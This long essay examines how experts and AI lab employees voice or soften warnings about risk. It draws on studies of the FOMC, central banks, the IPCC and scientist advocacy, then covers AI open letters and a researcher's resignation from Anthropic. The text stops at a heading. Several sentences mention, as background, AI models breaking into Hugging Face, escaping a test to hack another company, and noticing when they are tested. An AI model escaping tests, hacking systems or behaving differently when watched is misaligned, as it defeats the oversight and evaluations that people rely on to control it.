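Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, asked whether publishing what committee members said also did some good. Members who want to look competent may prepare more if outsiders will read their remarks, which economists call the discipline effect. They may also avoid standing out in case they are wrong, which is the conformity effect. Both effects should be strongest among newer members, because outsiders know the least about their ability.

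Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, and also counted each member's statements, questions and numbers. They focused on the 19 people who were on the committee when the transcripts came to light. After 1993, these members asked 29% fewer questions in the average policy discussion and made 16% fewer statements, but spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. They were arguing less and reading out more prepared remarks. Some of the decline in short exchanges may be due to light editing of the transcripts, which staff began after 1993.

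Many other things changed in the 1990s, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with members who had about 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve. When the committee discussed the economy, which members could prepare for, the newcomers' use of numbers rose by about half relative to the veterans', and they covered a wider range of topics. When it discussed what to do, the newcomers asked far fewer questions than before and kept to a narrower agenda. The estimated chance that they would go along with Greenspan also rose by 3.5% relative to the veterans. The effect is small, and across all members, dissent did not change significantly on the same measure.

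After 1993, other members, particularly Greenspan, also took up more of the topics that newer members raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. But influencing what a committee discusses doesn't necessarily improve its decisions.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, came closer to measuring the decisions themselves. They studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and estimated each member's competence, leaning toward high or low rates, and concern for reputation. They too found that disagreement fell once members expected publication, particularly among governors. But they estimated that members became more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because they suppressed their own leanings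 in order to look competent and impartial. Morris's theory of advisers who protect their reputation had allowed for such a benefit. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. The result depends heavily on the model, because they could not observe the right policy directly and had to infer it from the model.

These studies give some support to guarded speech. FOMC members argued more freely when they thought their words would never become public, and delaying publication by five years did not preserve that freedom. If a law made AI labs publish their internal safety debates, employees might bring better evidence to meetings but also object less. The Anthropic employee's report of little social penalty for radical views suggests that a lab that tells the public little may still have frank internal arguments.

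Publication can also move the real debate outside the official meeting. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors met the day before each FOMC meeting, without the regional presidents, for "a much truer give-and-take". Swank and colleagues argue that a committee can decide with less information when only some members join the real discussion. Calomiris (2020) also believes that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and points out that the regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. However, the governors might have agreed with the chairman more because they work in the same building and see the same staff analysis. Employees of an AI company who expect a court or regulator to read their email have a similar reason to hold difficult conversations by telephone instead.

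The numbers do not apply directly to AI. FOMC members debate one interest rate and vote on it, and within a few years people can judge roughly from inflation and unemployment whether they chose well. Nobody votes on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Survival would not show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, and after extinction no one would be left to check it. FOMC members also serve fixed terms, up to fourteen years for a governor. Lab employees have no such security and might hold back more than FOMC members did, though the transcripts cannot show how much more.

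### One voice or many

Central bankers have a practical reason to agree on what they say in public. Interest rates on mortgages and business loans depend partly on what investors expect the central bank to do next. If one official hints at higher rates and another at lower ones, borrowers and lenders may plan for the wrong outcome. In the early years of the euro, finance ministers and central bankers agreed that officials other than the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) would comment less on the currency, to avoid confusing investors.

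The argument is at least as strong in politics. A legislator who hears one expert put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another put it near zero may decide that the experts know nothing and that the bill can wait. A company that opposes the bill needs only one respected scientist to say that the danger is remote. But two scientists who disagree about extinction may both want the government to test new models, and if they talk only about testing, their opponents have less to exploit. This isn't deceptive as long as they don't claim to agree about the rest.

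Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007), in *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members*, compared three central banks that had made different choices:

| Central bank | How members decided | How members spoke in public |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | By consensus | As individuals |
| Bank of England | As individuals | With one voice |
| European Central Bank | By consensus | With one voice |

One study measured how well financial markets predicted central banks' decisions and how strongly markets reacted when officials spoke. The Federal Reserve and the ECB did equally well on both measures, even though Federal Reserve officials gave their own opinions in speeches and ECB officials spoke more uniformly.

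This result is useful evidence against the claim that experts must speak with one voice to be understood, but it compares only a few institutions, which differed in many other ways. The Federal Reserve also had an unusually dominant chairman in Greenspan, so investors could listen to the other members and still know whose opinion mattered most. No one in AI safety has that position. Bond traders are also paid to interpret small differences between officials, while most voters and legislators have only a few minutes for AI risk.

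A central bank can also announce a single decision and still show disagreement by publishing its members' votes. Members of the Bank of England's committee dissented in about 17% of votes in the years after mid-1998, according to Meade, more than twice the rate at the FOMC. The published votes let the public see how large the minority was. A coalition of AI safety groups usually publishes only what all its members accept, so a reader cannot tell whether they agreed on everything important or avoided the subjects that divided them. The coalition could instead publish a range of members' estimates alongside a shared recommendation. This would give opponents something to quote, but it would also make it harder to accuse the coalition of hiding its doubts.

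### Climate scientists and "least drama"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that asks hundreds of scientists to assess what research has established about the climate. Governments approve the summaries line by line. Opponents of climate policy have often accused the panel's authors of alarmism.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that the scientists had tended to understate climate change rather than exaggerate it. They reviewed comparisons between projections and observations, and found that the IPCC's assessments of the physical science had underestimated at least some important features of global warming. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Their other examples were predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

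Brysse and colleagues suggested that the cause could be the norms of science itself, such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. They did not blame employers or funders. A scientist who has learned to distrust dramatic results will demand more evidence for an alarming number than for a reassuring one. Such a scientist can be candid and still mislead people, because the caution affects their beliefs as well as their statements. AI researchers trained in the same norms could underestimate a danger even if they had no employer to please.

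Sea level is the best-known case. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, compared measurements from recent decades with the projections in the IPCC's third and fourth reports. Satellites recorded a rise of 3.2 millimeters a year, 60% faster than the 2 millimeters the IPCC had projected, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated*. Rahmstorf and his co-authors thought a temporary burst of melting ice was unlikely to explain this, because the faster rise closely followed the rise in temperature.

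But the same comparison found that global temperature had closely followed the IPCC's best estimates, especially once Rahmstorf and his co-authors removed the short-term effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. If IPCC scientists had been toning everything down, the temperature projections should have been too low as well. Rahmstorf pointed out that sea-level rise is much more complex than the physics of warming. The low sea-level projections may therefore reflect poor models as much as reticence, though scientists who distrust their models still have to decide how much of the possible danger to mention.

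Brysse and colleagues noted that the IPCC had also overestimated some features of the climate, though less often. In its first report, in 1990, the panel projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions went unchecked. The world has warmed more slowly than that, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than the scenario assumed. In its 2007 report, the panel claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it withdrew the claim in 2010. Brysse and colleagues chose cases that illustrated their idea rather than sampling projections at random, so their work shows that experts can understate risks, but not how often they do.

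A panel can also understate a risk by leaving out what it cannot calculate. The range for sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2007 report excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not yet understand them well enough. The IPCC disclosed this, but a planner who read only the range saw a lower maximum than many scientists thought possible. The danger of losing control of AI is similarly hard to calculate. A careful report on AI might give exact benchmark scores but only a sentence of general concern about catastrophe, and a hurried reader could assume there is no danger because the report gives no number for it.

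Climate is a limited guide to AI risk because climate scientists share well-established physics and can check their projections against satellites and tide gauges. Where they have tended to err toward calm, measurements of rising seas exposed the error. People who study AI can check forecasts of what models will be able to do, but no series of measurements shows whether estimates of extinction risk have been too high or too low. Climate scientists' underestimates of sea level therefore don't establish that the true risk from AI is higher than experts say. Many of the people who give the highest estimates chose to work on AI safety because they were already worried, which could push their errors the other way.

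### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect to lose credibility. John Kotcher, who studies climate communication, described "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy" in the Eos article *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) tested this belief with a national survey experiment in the United States. Each participant read one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist, then rated the scientist's credibility. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to calling for strong action or for a particular policy. Because participants were assigned posts at random, differences between the groups' ratings could be attributed to the posts.

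The scientist lost no credibility by calling for strong action on climate change or by recommending limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Credibility fell only when the scientist recommended more nuclear power plants. None of the six statements changed how much participants trusted climate scientists in general. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists could do some kinds of advocacy without damaging their credibility. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences.

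Later experiments suggest that the effect of recommending a solution on a scientist's credibility depends on the subject and the proposal. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues varied both, using flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather as subjects. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility for some combinations and lowered it for one. Participants' guesses about motive helped explain the difference. They trusted a scientist more if they thought the aim was to serve the public rather than to persuade people.

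Taking sides in an election can damage a reputation more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the researcher Floyd Zhang later showed the endorsement to a random selection of Americans. Biden supporters who saw it hardly changed their views, but Trump supporters, whom the journal most needed to persuade, trusted *Nature* much less as a source of information and also lost some trust in scientists generally.

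These experiments suggest that AI researchers could say more in public than many of them do. A former OpenAI researcher recalled a fear of speaking publicly that resembles climate scientists' exaggerated fear of advocacy. A researcher who says that AI could be catastrophic and that governments should act is probably in a similar position to the climate scientist who called for strong action. One who calls for closing every frontier lab makes a more specific and more disputed demand, and may lose credibility with people who dislike it. If AI safety becomes attached to one political party, even mild statements could make supporters of the other party trust researchers less.

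None of the experiments tested a claim as extreme as human extinction. Most Americans had heard of climate change for decades before Kotcher's survey, so a warning about it could not make a scientist seem eccentric the way a warning about AI killing everyone might. Participants were also members of the general public judging a stranger after reading one short post, so their answers cannot show how a congressional aide or a lab manager would react to someone they deal with regularly.

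## How open letters trade explicitness for signatures

A researcher who is afraid to warn about AI on their own can sign a statement with hundreds of others. If enough people sign, the public learns that the worry is common, and each signer is harder to punish or dismiss as a crank. But all the signers have to accept the same words, so the letter may say much less than many of them believe.

### Why cautious signers set the wording

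Suppose organizers approach 1,000 employees of AI companies. They also want the chief scientist of one company, whose name would get the letter into the newspapers. In this invented example, each person will sign anything up to a certain strength:

| Wording | Employees who would sign | Would the chief scientist sign? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could bring serious risks | 950 | Yes |
| Governments should build the means to slow AI, in case they need it | 800 | Yes |
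| Governments should slow AI now | 350 | No |
| Governments should ban the most powerful AI because it could kill everyone | 150 | No |

The organizers can choose between a bold letter with few signatures and a mild one with many, unless they need the chief scientist to sign. In that case, they can ask for nothing stronger than the means to slow AI. The 800 employees who then sign this mild request include 150 who want a ban, and a reader cannot tell which ones they are.

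An open letter is likely to get softer with each additional signer the organizers need. If each needed signer has a 90% chance of accepting a bold sentence, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 35% with ten signers and 4% with thirty. Adding claims also reduces the number of people willing to sign. If each claim independently puts off 10% of people, a letter with one claim keeps 90% of its potential signers and a letter with five keeps 59%.

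In the online discussion *Statement on AI Extinction*, someone who had helped run a petition against exposing a blogger's real name recalled that conservative wording had won more high-profile signers. A letter is also hard to strengthen later, because everyone who has already signed would have to agree to the change.

### Three statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few worked at the leading labs. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. More than 350 people signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

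The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also worried "people might object to small details" in a longer text. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. The new statement had even less, but Meyer noted that it left out the call for a pause, and thought company leaders liked it because it did not limit what they could do next.

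In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Anyone could sign. Early signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

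*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from employees of the labs themselves, and asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Make the risk a global priority | Ban superintelligence until two conditions hold | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI |
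| Danger it names | Extinction | Extinction, among others, in an introductory note | Progress too fast to understand or control |
| Signers | Over 350 at launch, mostly AI experts and executives | 71,390 at one count, from the general public and many fields | 1,224 lab employees a day after release |
| Lab leaders | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None of the US chief executives invited to sign | Anthropic's chief executive; chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

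Lab leaders have signed a statement that mentioned extinction but made no specific demand, and a letter that made a modest demand but did not mention extinction. They did not sign the statement that both mentioned extinction and made a demand that would have hurt their business. Three statements are too few to prove a rule, and the organizers and the state of AI also differed each time. Still, one would expect this pattern if cautious signers set the wording.

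### What the lab employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The letter's signers warn that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need a way to buy time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

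The open letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

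That headline was wrong, because the letter asked only for preparation. Careful wording protects signers only as long as reporters repeat it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more accurately that the signers wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

On the evening of the release, Andrew Trask counted signers by company and compared them with the number of employees shown on LinkedIn, a professional networking site:

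| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough estimates. LinkedIn counts everyone who lists a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who have left. It also counts salespeople and lawyers, who may not have been asked to sign. If a third of the people listed at Anthropic did technical work and only they signed, 29% of the technical staff signed. The figure for Google is the least reliable. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so the LinkedIn number must cover only part of the company. Trask counted signers by searching the letter's website for company names, and some signers gave their employer simply as Google, so the count may include people outside that part.

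Mowshowitz noticed that the organizers seemed to have concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. Differences in signing rates between the companies don't necessarily reflect how worried their staff are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed, so other employees had little to fear by signing, and a few may have felt they should. Google gave its employees no such public encouragement.

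### What governments have done since

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety, and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The letter may not have led to this, since the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Meanwhile, President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later in September, the two countries said they would also set up a communication channel for AI, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

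An alert system would notify a government that something had gone wrong abroad, but it would not slow anyone down. The bills before Congress in December would let the US government block dangerous models, which is closer to what the letter's signers asked for, though they wanted an international effort.

Readers of Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether such letters work. One argued that employees have power over their managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive, but not over US foreign policy. This reader compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons, and said politicians mostly ignored those physicists even though physicists had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found the letter very useful because policymakers know they can't judge which risks matter, and a credible public signal helps them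 justify acting.

Some of the signers soon went further than the letter. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (Lexie White, 2026) reports that by mid-September Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and that other major developers had backed it. An employee who had found it risky in July to ask for a slowdown could now cite a chief executive's essay.

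### Was the letter too soft?

Mowshowitz thinks the danger is graver than the letter suggests, but he endorsed it anyway. He argued that the letter was as explicit as it could be for the number of signers it attracted. It calls for preparation instead of action, so people can sign even if they think it is too early to slow down. It uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shut down". It does not spell out the threat to human survival, so nobody has to endorse a particular view of it. Mowshowitz thought the case for preparing was strong enough that people who disagreed about all these questions could still support it.

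Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was glad the letter existed but called it "a far cry from real candor". He went through it clause by clause in a response that Mowshowitz reprinted.

The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance that AI will destroy civilization at 2% to 20% and others who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the softest in the letter.

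Soares also objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. Mowshowitz would have preferred "potential upside", but thought Soares was too harsh about the kind of wording people fight over in private.

The main disagreement was about the words "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of recent incidents, such as models escaping from a test and hacking another company. Signers, however, could be thinking of AI that copies itself, improves its own intelligence and eventually displaces humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice.

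Soares thought that "security measures" and "oversight" were no answer to machines that can rapidly improve themselves, and that mentioning them made the problem sound manageable. Mowshowitz answered that both would help, and that the signers had not claimed they would be enough. He thought people should first agree on necessary steps and argue later about what else was needed.

Soares suggested saying instead that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may" already protects signers from committing themselves, so the rest of the sentence can be blunt. Mowshowitz preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers.

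Mowshowitz is probably right about that, given how few lab employees signed the 2023 pause letter and how lab leaders responded to the 2025 statement. But nobody outside the drafting process knows how many signers would have refused to sign the blunter sentence, or whether the famous ones would have been among them.

Soares has the stronger point about "emerging risks". Readers can allow for a familiar hedge like "may", but a reader who thinks the letter is about hacking cannot correct for a meaning they never thought of. Ambiguity also leaves others to decide what the letter asks for. About a week after the letter's release, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave its own definition of pacing, which was moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. It then proposed starting with domestic regulation, although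 the letter had asked for an international effort.

### Signers who said more in their own names

Signers could add comments on the letter's website, which described the comments as personal and not necessarily the views of any company. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought governments might urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development" in the near future.

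Others wanted much less. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder to find.

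These people all signed the same letter, so without the comments a reader could not have distinguished Carroll's views from viemccoy's. The comments also make up for some of the letter's vagueness by showing that an employee could be much blunter than the letter and still sign it. But the site had only 100 comments when it listed 1,386 signers, so about 93% of signers had not commented. Many may have had nothing to add, and some may have preferred to say no more than the agreed text.

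### Why people who favored a ban declined to sign for one

In 2025 the organizers of a different statement privately asked people who had worked on AI alignment, mostly outside the frontier labs, to support a ban on superintelligence. Some agreed that a ban would be good but refused to sign.

Many of them objected to the wording. They thought a term was ambiguous, preferred their own phrasing, or wanted the statement to mention a danger they cared about. Some worried that the ban would be permanent, or that the text did not explain how to lift it. Others thought they were not expert enough, or that recommending a policy required more thought than describing a risk.

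Some researchers refused to sign because they worried that the AI safety community had limited political influence and should save it until after a catastrophe, when politicians would be more willing to act. A few others did not want to be in the public eye.

The organizers replied that any law can be repealed, that signers could publish their reservations elsewhere, and that people need to understand the danger before a crisis to respond well to it. They accepted that no one should sign a text that misstates their views. One reader thought the organizers should have asked the researchers whose signatures they most wanted what they would sign, then drafted the statement from their answers, instead of writing it first and then looking for signers. That would win more signatures but give cautious researchers even more control over the wording.

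Employees of frontier labs had other reasons not to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. One OpenAI employee disagreed with it because superintelligence had no agreed definition and a ban might drive development into secrecy. The employee still encouraged colleagues who supported the statement to sign, and did not expect them to suffer for it. Someone who had signed the 2023 statement would happily have signed this one if it had required only scientific consensus, but declined because of a single clause that would make critical decisions depend on public opinion.

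Fear also affected who signed. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote that someone at a top company would have signed but worried about the effect on his career (Tegmark (2025), *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). Tegmark therefore invited employees to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. This could help employees who, as in Kuran's model, will speak only once enough others have, but not people who really disagree with the letter.

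### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark claims the AI safety community has increasingly split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think superintelligence is inevitable and trust their own company or country to build it more than they trust others. The other thinks nobody should race, because superintelligence could escape control, take power from people or kill them. Tegmark associates the racing camp with voluntary commitments by companies, and its opponents with binding safety standards like those for medicines.

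He argues that the 2023 statement hid this division because people from both camps signed it. The 2025 statement was meant to make it visible. He invited the chief executives of all the US frontier labs to sign, and none did. He cautioned, however, that working for a lab does not determine which camp a person belongs to.

Two people can agree that AI might cause extinction and still disagree about whether Anthropic should build it first. This distinction is useful to a legislator who thinks everyone worried about AI wants the same thing. One supporter of the 2025 statement wrote in the discussion that the old alliance had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who are trying to build it.

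But signatures are a poor way to sort people into camps. The person who objected only to the clause about public support would count as a supporter of racing. Another critic wanted strong global coordination but thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone and that researchers should also prepare for a rushed outcome. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called the two-camp framing counterproductive.

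*Pacing the Frontier* does not fit the division well. Its signers work for companies that are racing to build AI, and they asked for a way for those companies to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk going first. Someone who believes this may sincerely want a treaty while building AI quickly. A critic can reasonably reply that the belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

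### What a signature count reveals about private belief

A letter signed by 1,224 lab employees shows that at least that many are willing to endorse its words under their names or pseudonyms, but it is less reliable evidence of what they believe. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement and then saw headlines about experts warning of extinction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote within days, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023). He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought he was agreeing that AI deserved similar effort.

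In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was still far away. They argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centers if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. But a leader who believes this may keep going because they expect rivals to carry on and see no point in stopping alone. Still, Schneier's case shows that some signers believed less than the public assumed.

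Other signers hold stronger views than the text they sign expresses, as Gao's and Carroll's comments show. Hendrycks told Roose that the 2023 statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private. Readers can't tell from the number of signatures on a mild text how many signers hold stronger views, or how strong those views are.

An open letter shows even less about people who did not sign. By Trask's figures, about 96% of the people listed at the three companies had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first evening. Some thought the letter too strong, some thought it too weak, some were afraid, and some did not hear about it in time.

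The growth of the list is weak evidence that most employees willing to sign had done so before the letter was published. The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026), and the letter's site later showed 1,386, a total rise of 22%. If hundreds of worried employees had been waiting for others to go first, the number might have jumped once the first names were public and two companies had endorsed the letter. These figures can't rule out that many employees held stronger views than the letter expressed, because signing a mild letter gave them no way to show it.

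Organizers could recover some of this information by adding an optional, stronger sentence with its own list of names. In the invented example, readers would see that 800 employees wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown and that 150 of them wanted a ban. But the chief scientist might refuse to sign a letter that included a call for a ban, even an optional one.

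## What people say when they resign

An employee who resigns gives up a salary, unvested shares and access to unreleased models. This gives listeners more reason to believe the employee's warning than a mild open letter, which employees can sign at little risk, especially if the chief executive has signed it too.

### When a resignation is convincing

A costly signal is an act that people believe because it requires a sacrifice that someone insincere would not make. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree that taught nothing useful for the job. In his model, the degree is still evidence of ability because less able people find it harder to earn.

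Resignations can work in a similar way. Suppose some researchers at a lab really fear what it is building, while others only want attention. A public resignation tells listeners which kind of researcher they are hearing if:

gain to the insincere < cost of resigning < gain to the sincere

A researcher who resigns loses pay, shares and influence, though the next job may offset some or all of that loss. Sincere and insincere researchers may both gain publicity, but a sincere one also gets to stop helping with something dangerous and has a chance of slowing it down.

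Forfeited shares are the easiest cost of resigning to measure. Suppose publicity is worth $500,000 to an insincere researcher, and leaving to warn people is worth $3 million to a sincere one. If leaving means forfeiting $1 million in shares, only sincere researchers resign. If it means forfeiting $200,000, both kinds may resign, and listeners learn nothing about sincerity. If it means forfeiting $5 million, even sincere researchers stay. As a lab's shares rise in value, resignations should therefore become rarer and more convincing.

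People vary too much for resignations to separate frightened researchers from the others perfectly, but what researchers give up by resigning can still make it strong evidence of fear. Suppose 2% of frightened researchers resign publicly in a given year, and 0.1% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a resignation would raise a listener's belief that a researcher is sincerely frightened from 50% to 95%, while staying would lower it only to 49.5%. The resignation shows the listener only that the researcher believes the warning, which could still be wrong.

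The two best-known precedents differ in what the speaker gave up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He probably gave up little by leaving, but he also had little to gain from publicity, since he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field, and he was casting doubt on his own life's work. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked his vested shares by refusing its non-disparagement terms. He kept the shares in the end, but he could not have counted on that when he refused, so his decision is still good evidence of his sincerity.

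### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. His job was to make models more capable, not to work on safety.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", though he criticized them for different reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake for civilization. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different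 conditions".

Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

Coxon had done pretraining research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he had spent only the last four months. Some reports said he had been in the job for three years and others four months, and Fortune wrongly said in a headline that he had spent three years at Anthropic. The difference affects how much weight his criticisms deserve, because he had far longer to observe OpenAI's culture than Anthropic's.

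Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving when he did was expensive. Mills contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

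Without a dollar figure for the Anthropic shares, outsiders cannot say exactly how much Coxon gave up. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which would have softened the loss. Those shares give him some interest in the industry's success, although the slowdown he wants would probably make them less valuable. The best evidence that he meant his warning is that he did not wait two months to collect his first Anthropic shares before posting it, as someone who wanted only attention could have done.

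The resignation is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He also said that models noticing when someone was testing them was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He published no document or test result, so readers cannot check his warning, which is the judgment of someone who has seen the work closely.

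The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani and the Associated Press (2026). Mills reported 115 million views by Wednesday evening, and Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon. These are counts of views, and one person can view a post several times, so probably far fewer people read the warning.

### The colleagues who agreed

Two Anthropic employees who had not resigned supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, opened the post that put the risk above 10% with the words "Jacob is correct here". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also thought the company was not clearly on track to find one. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

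Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and can only nudge them toward better behavior.

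According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems help build their own successors. Many headlines left out this qualification, so someone who read only that AI could kill everyone might have thought he meant the models already on sale.

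Anthropic did not contradict either employee. Its spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks, and cited the company's tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development. The company also favored a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. But Coxon had complained about development, and an agreement that covered only releases would not remove the danger of a lab using an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

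### What lawmakers did

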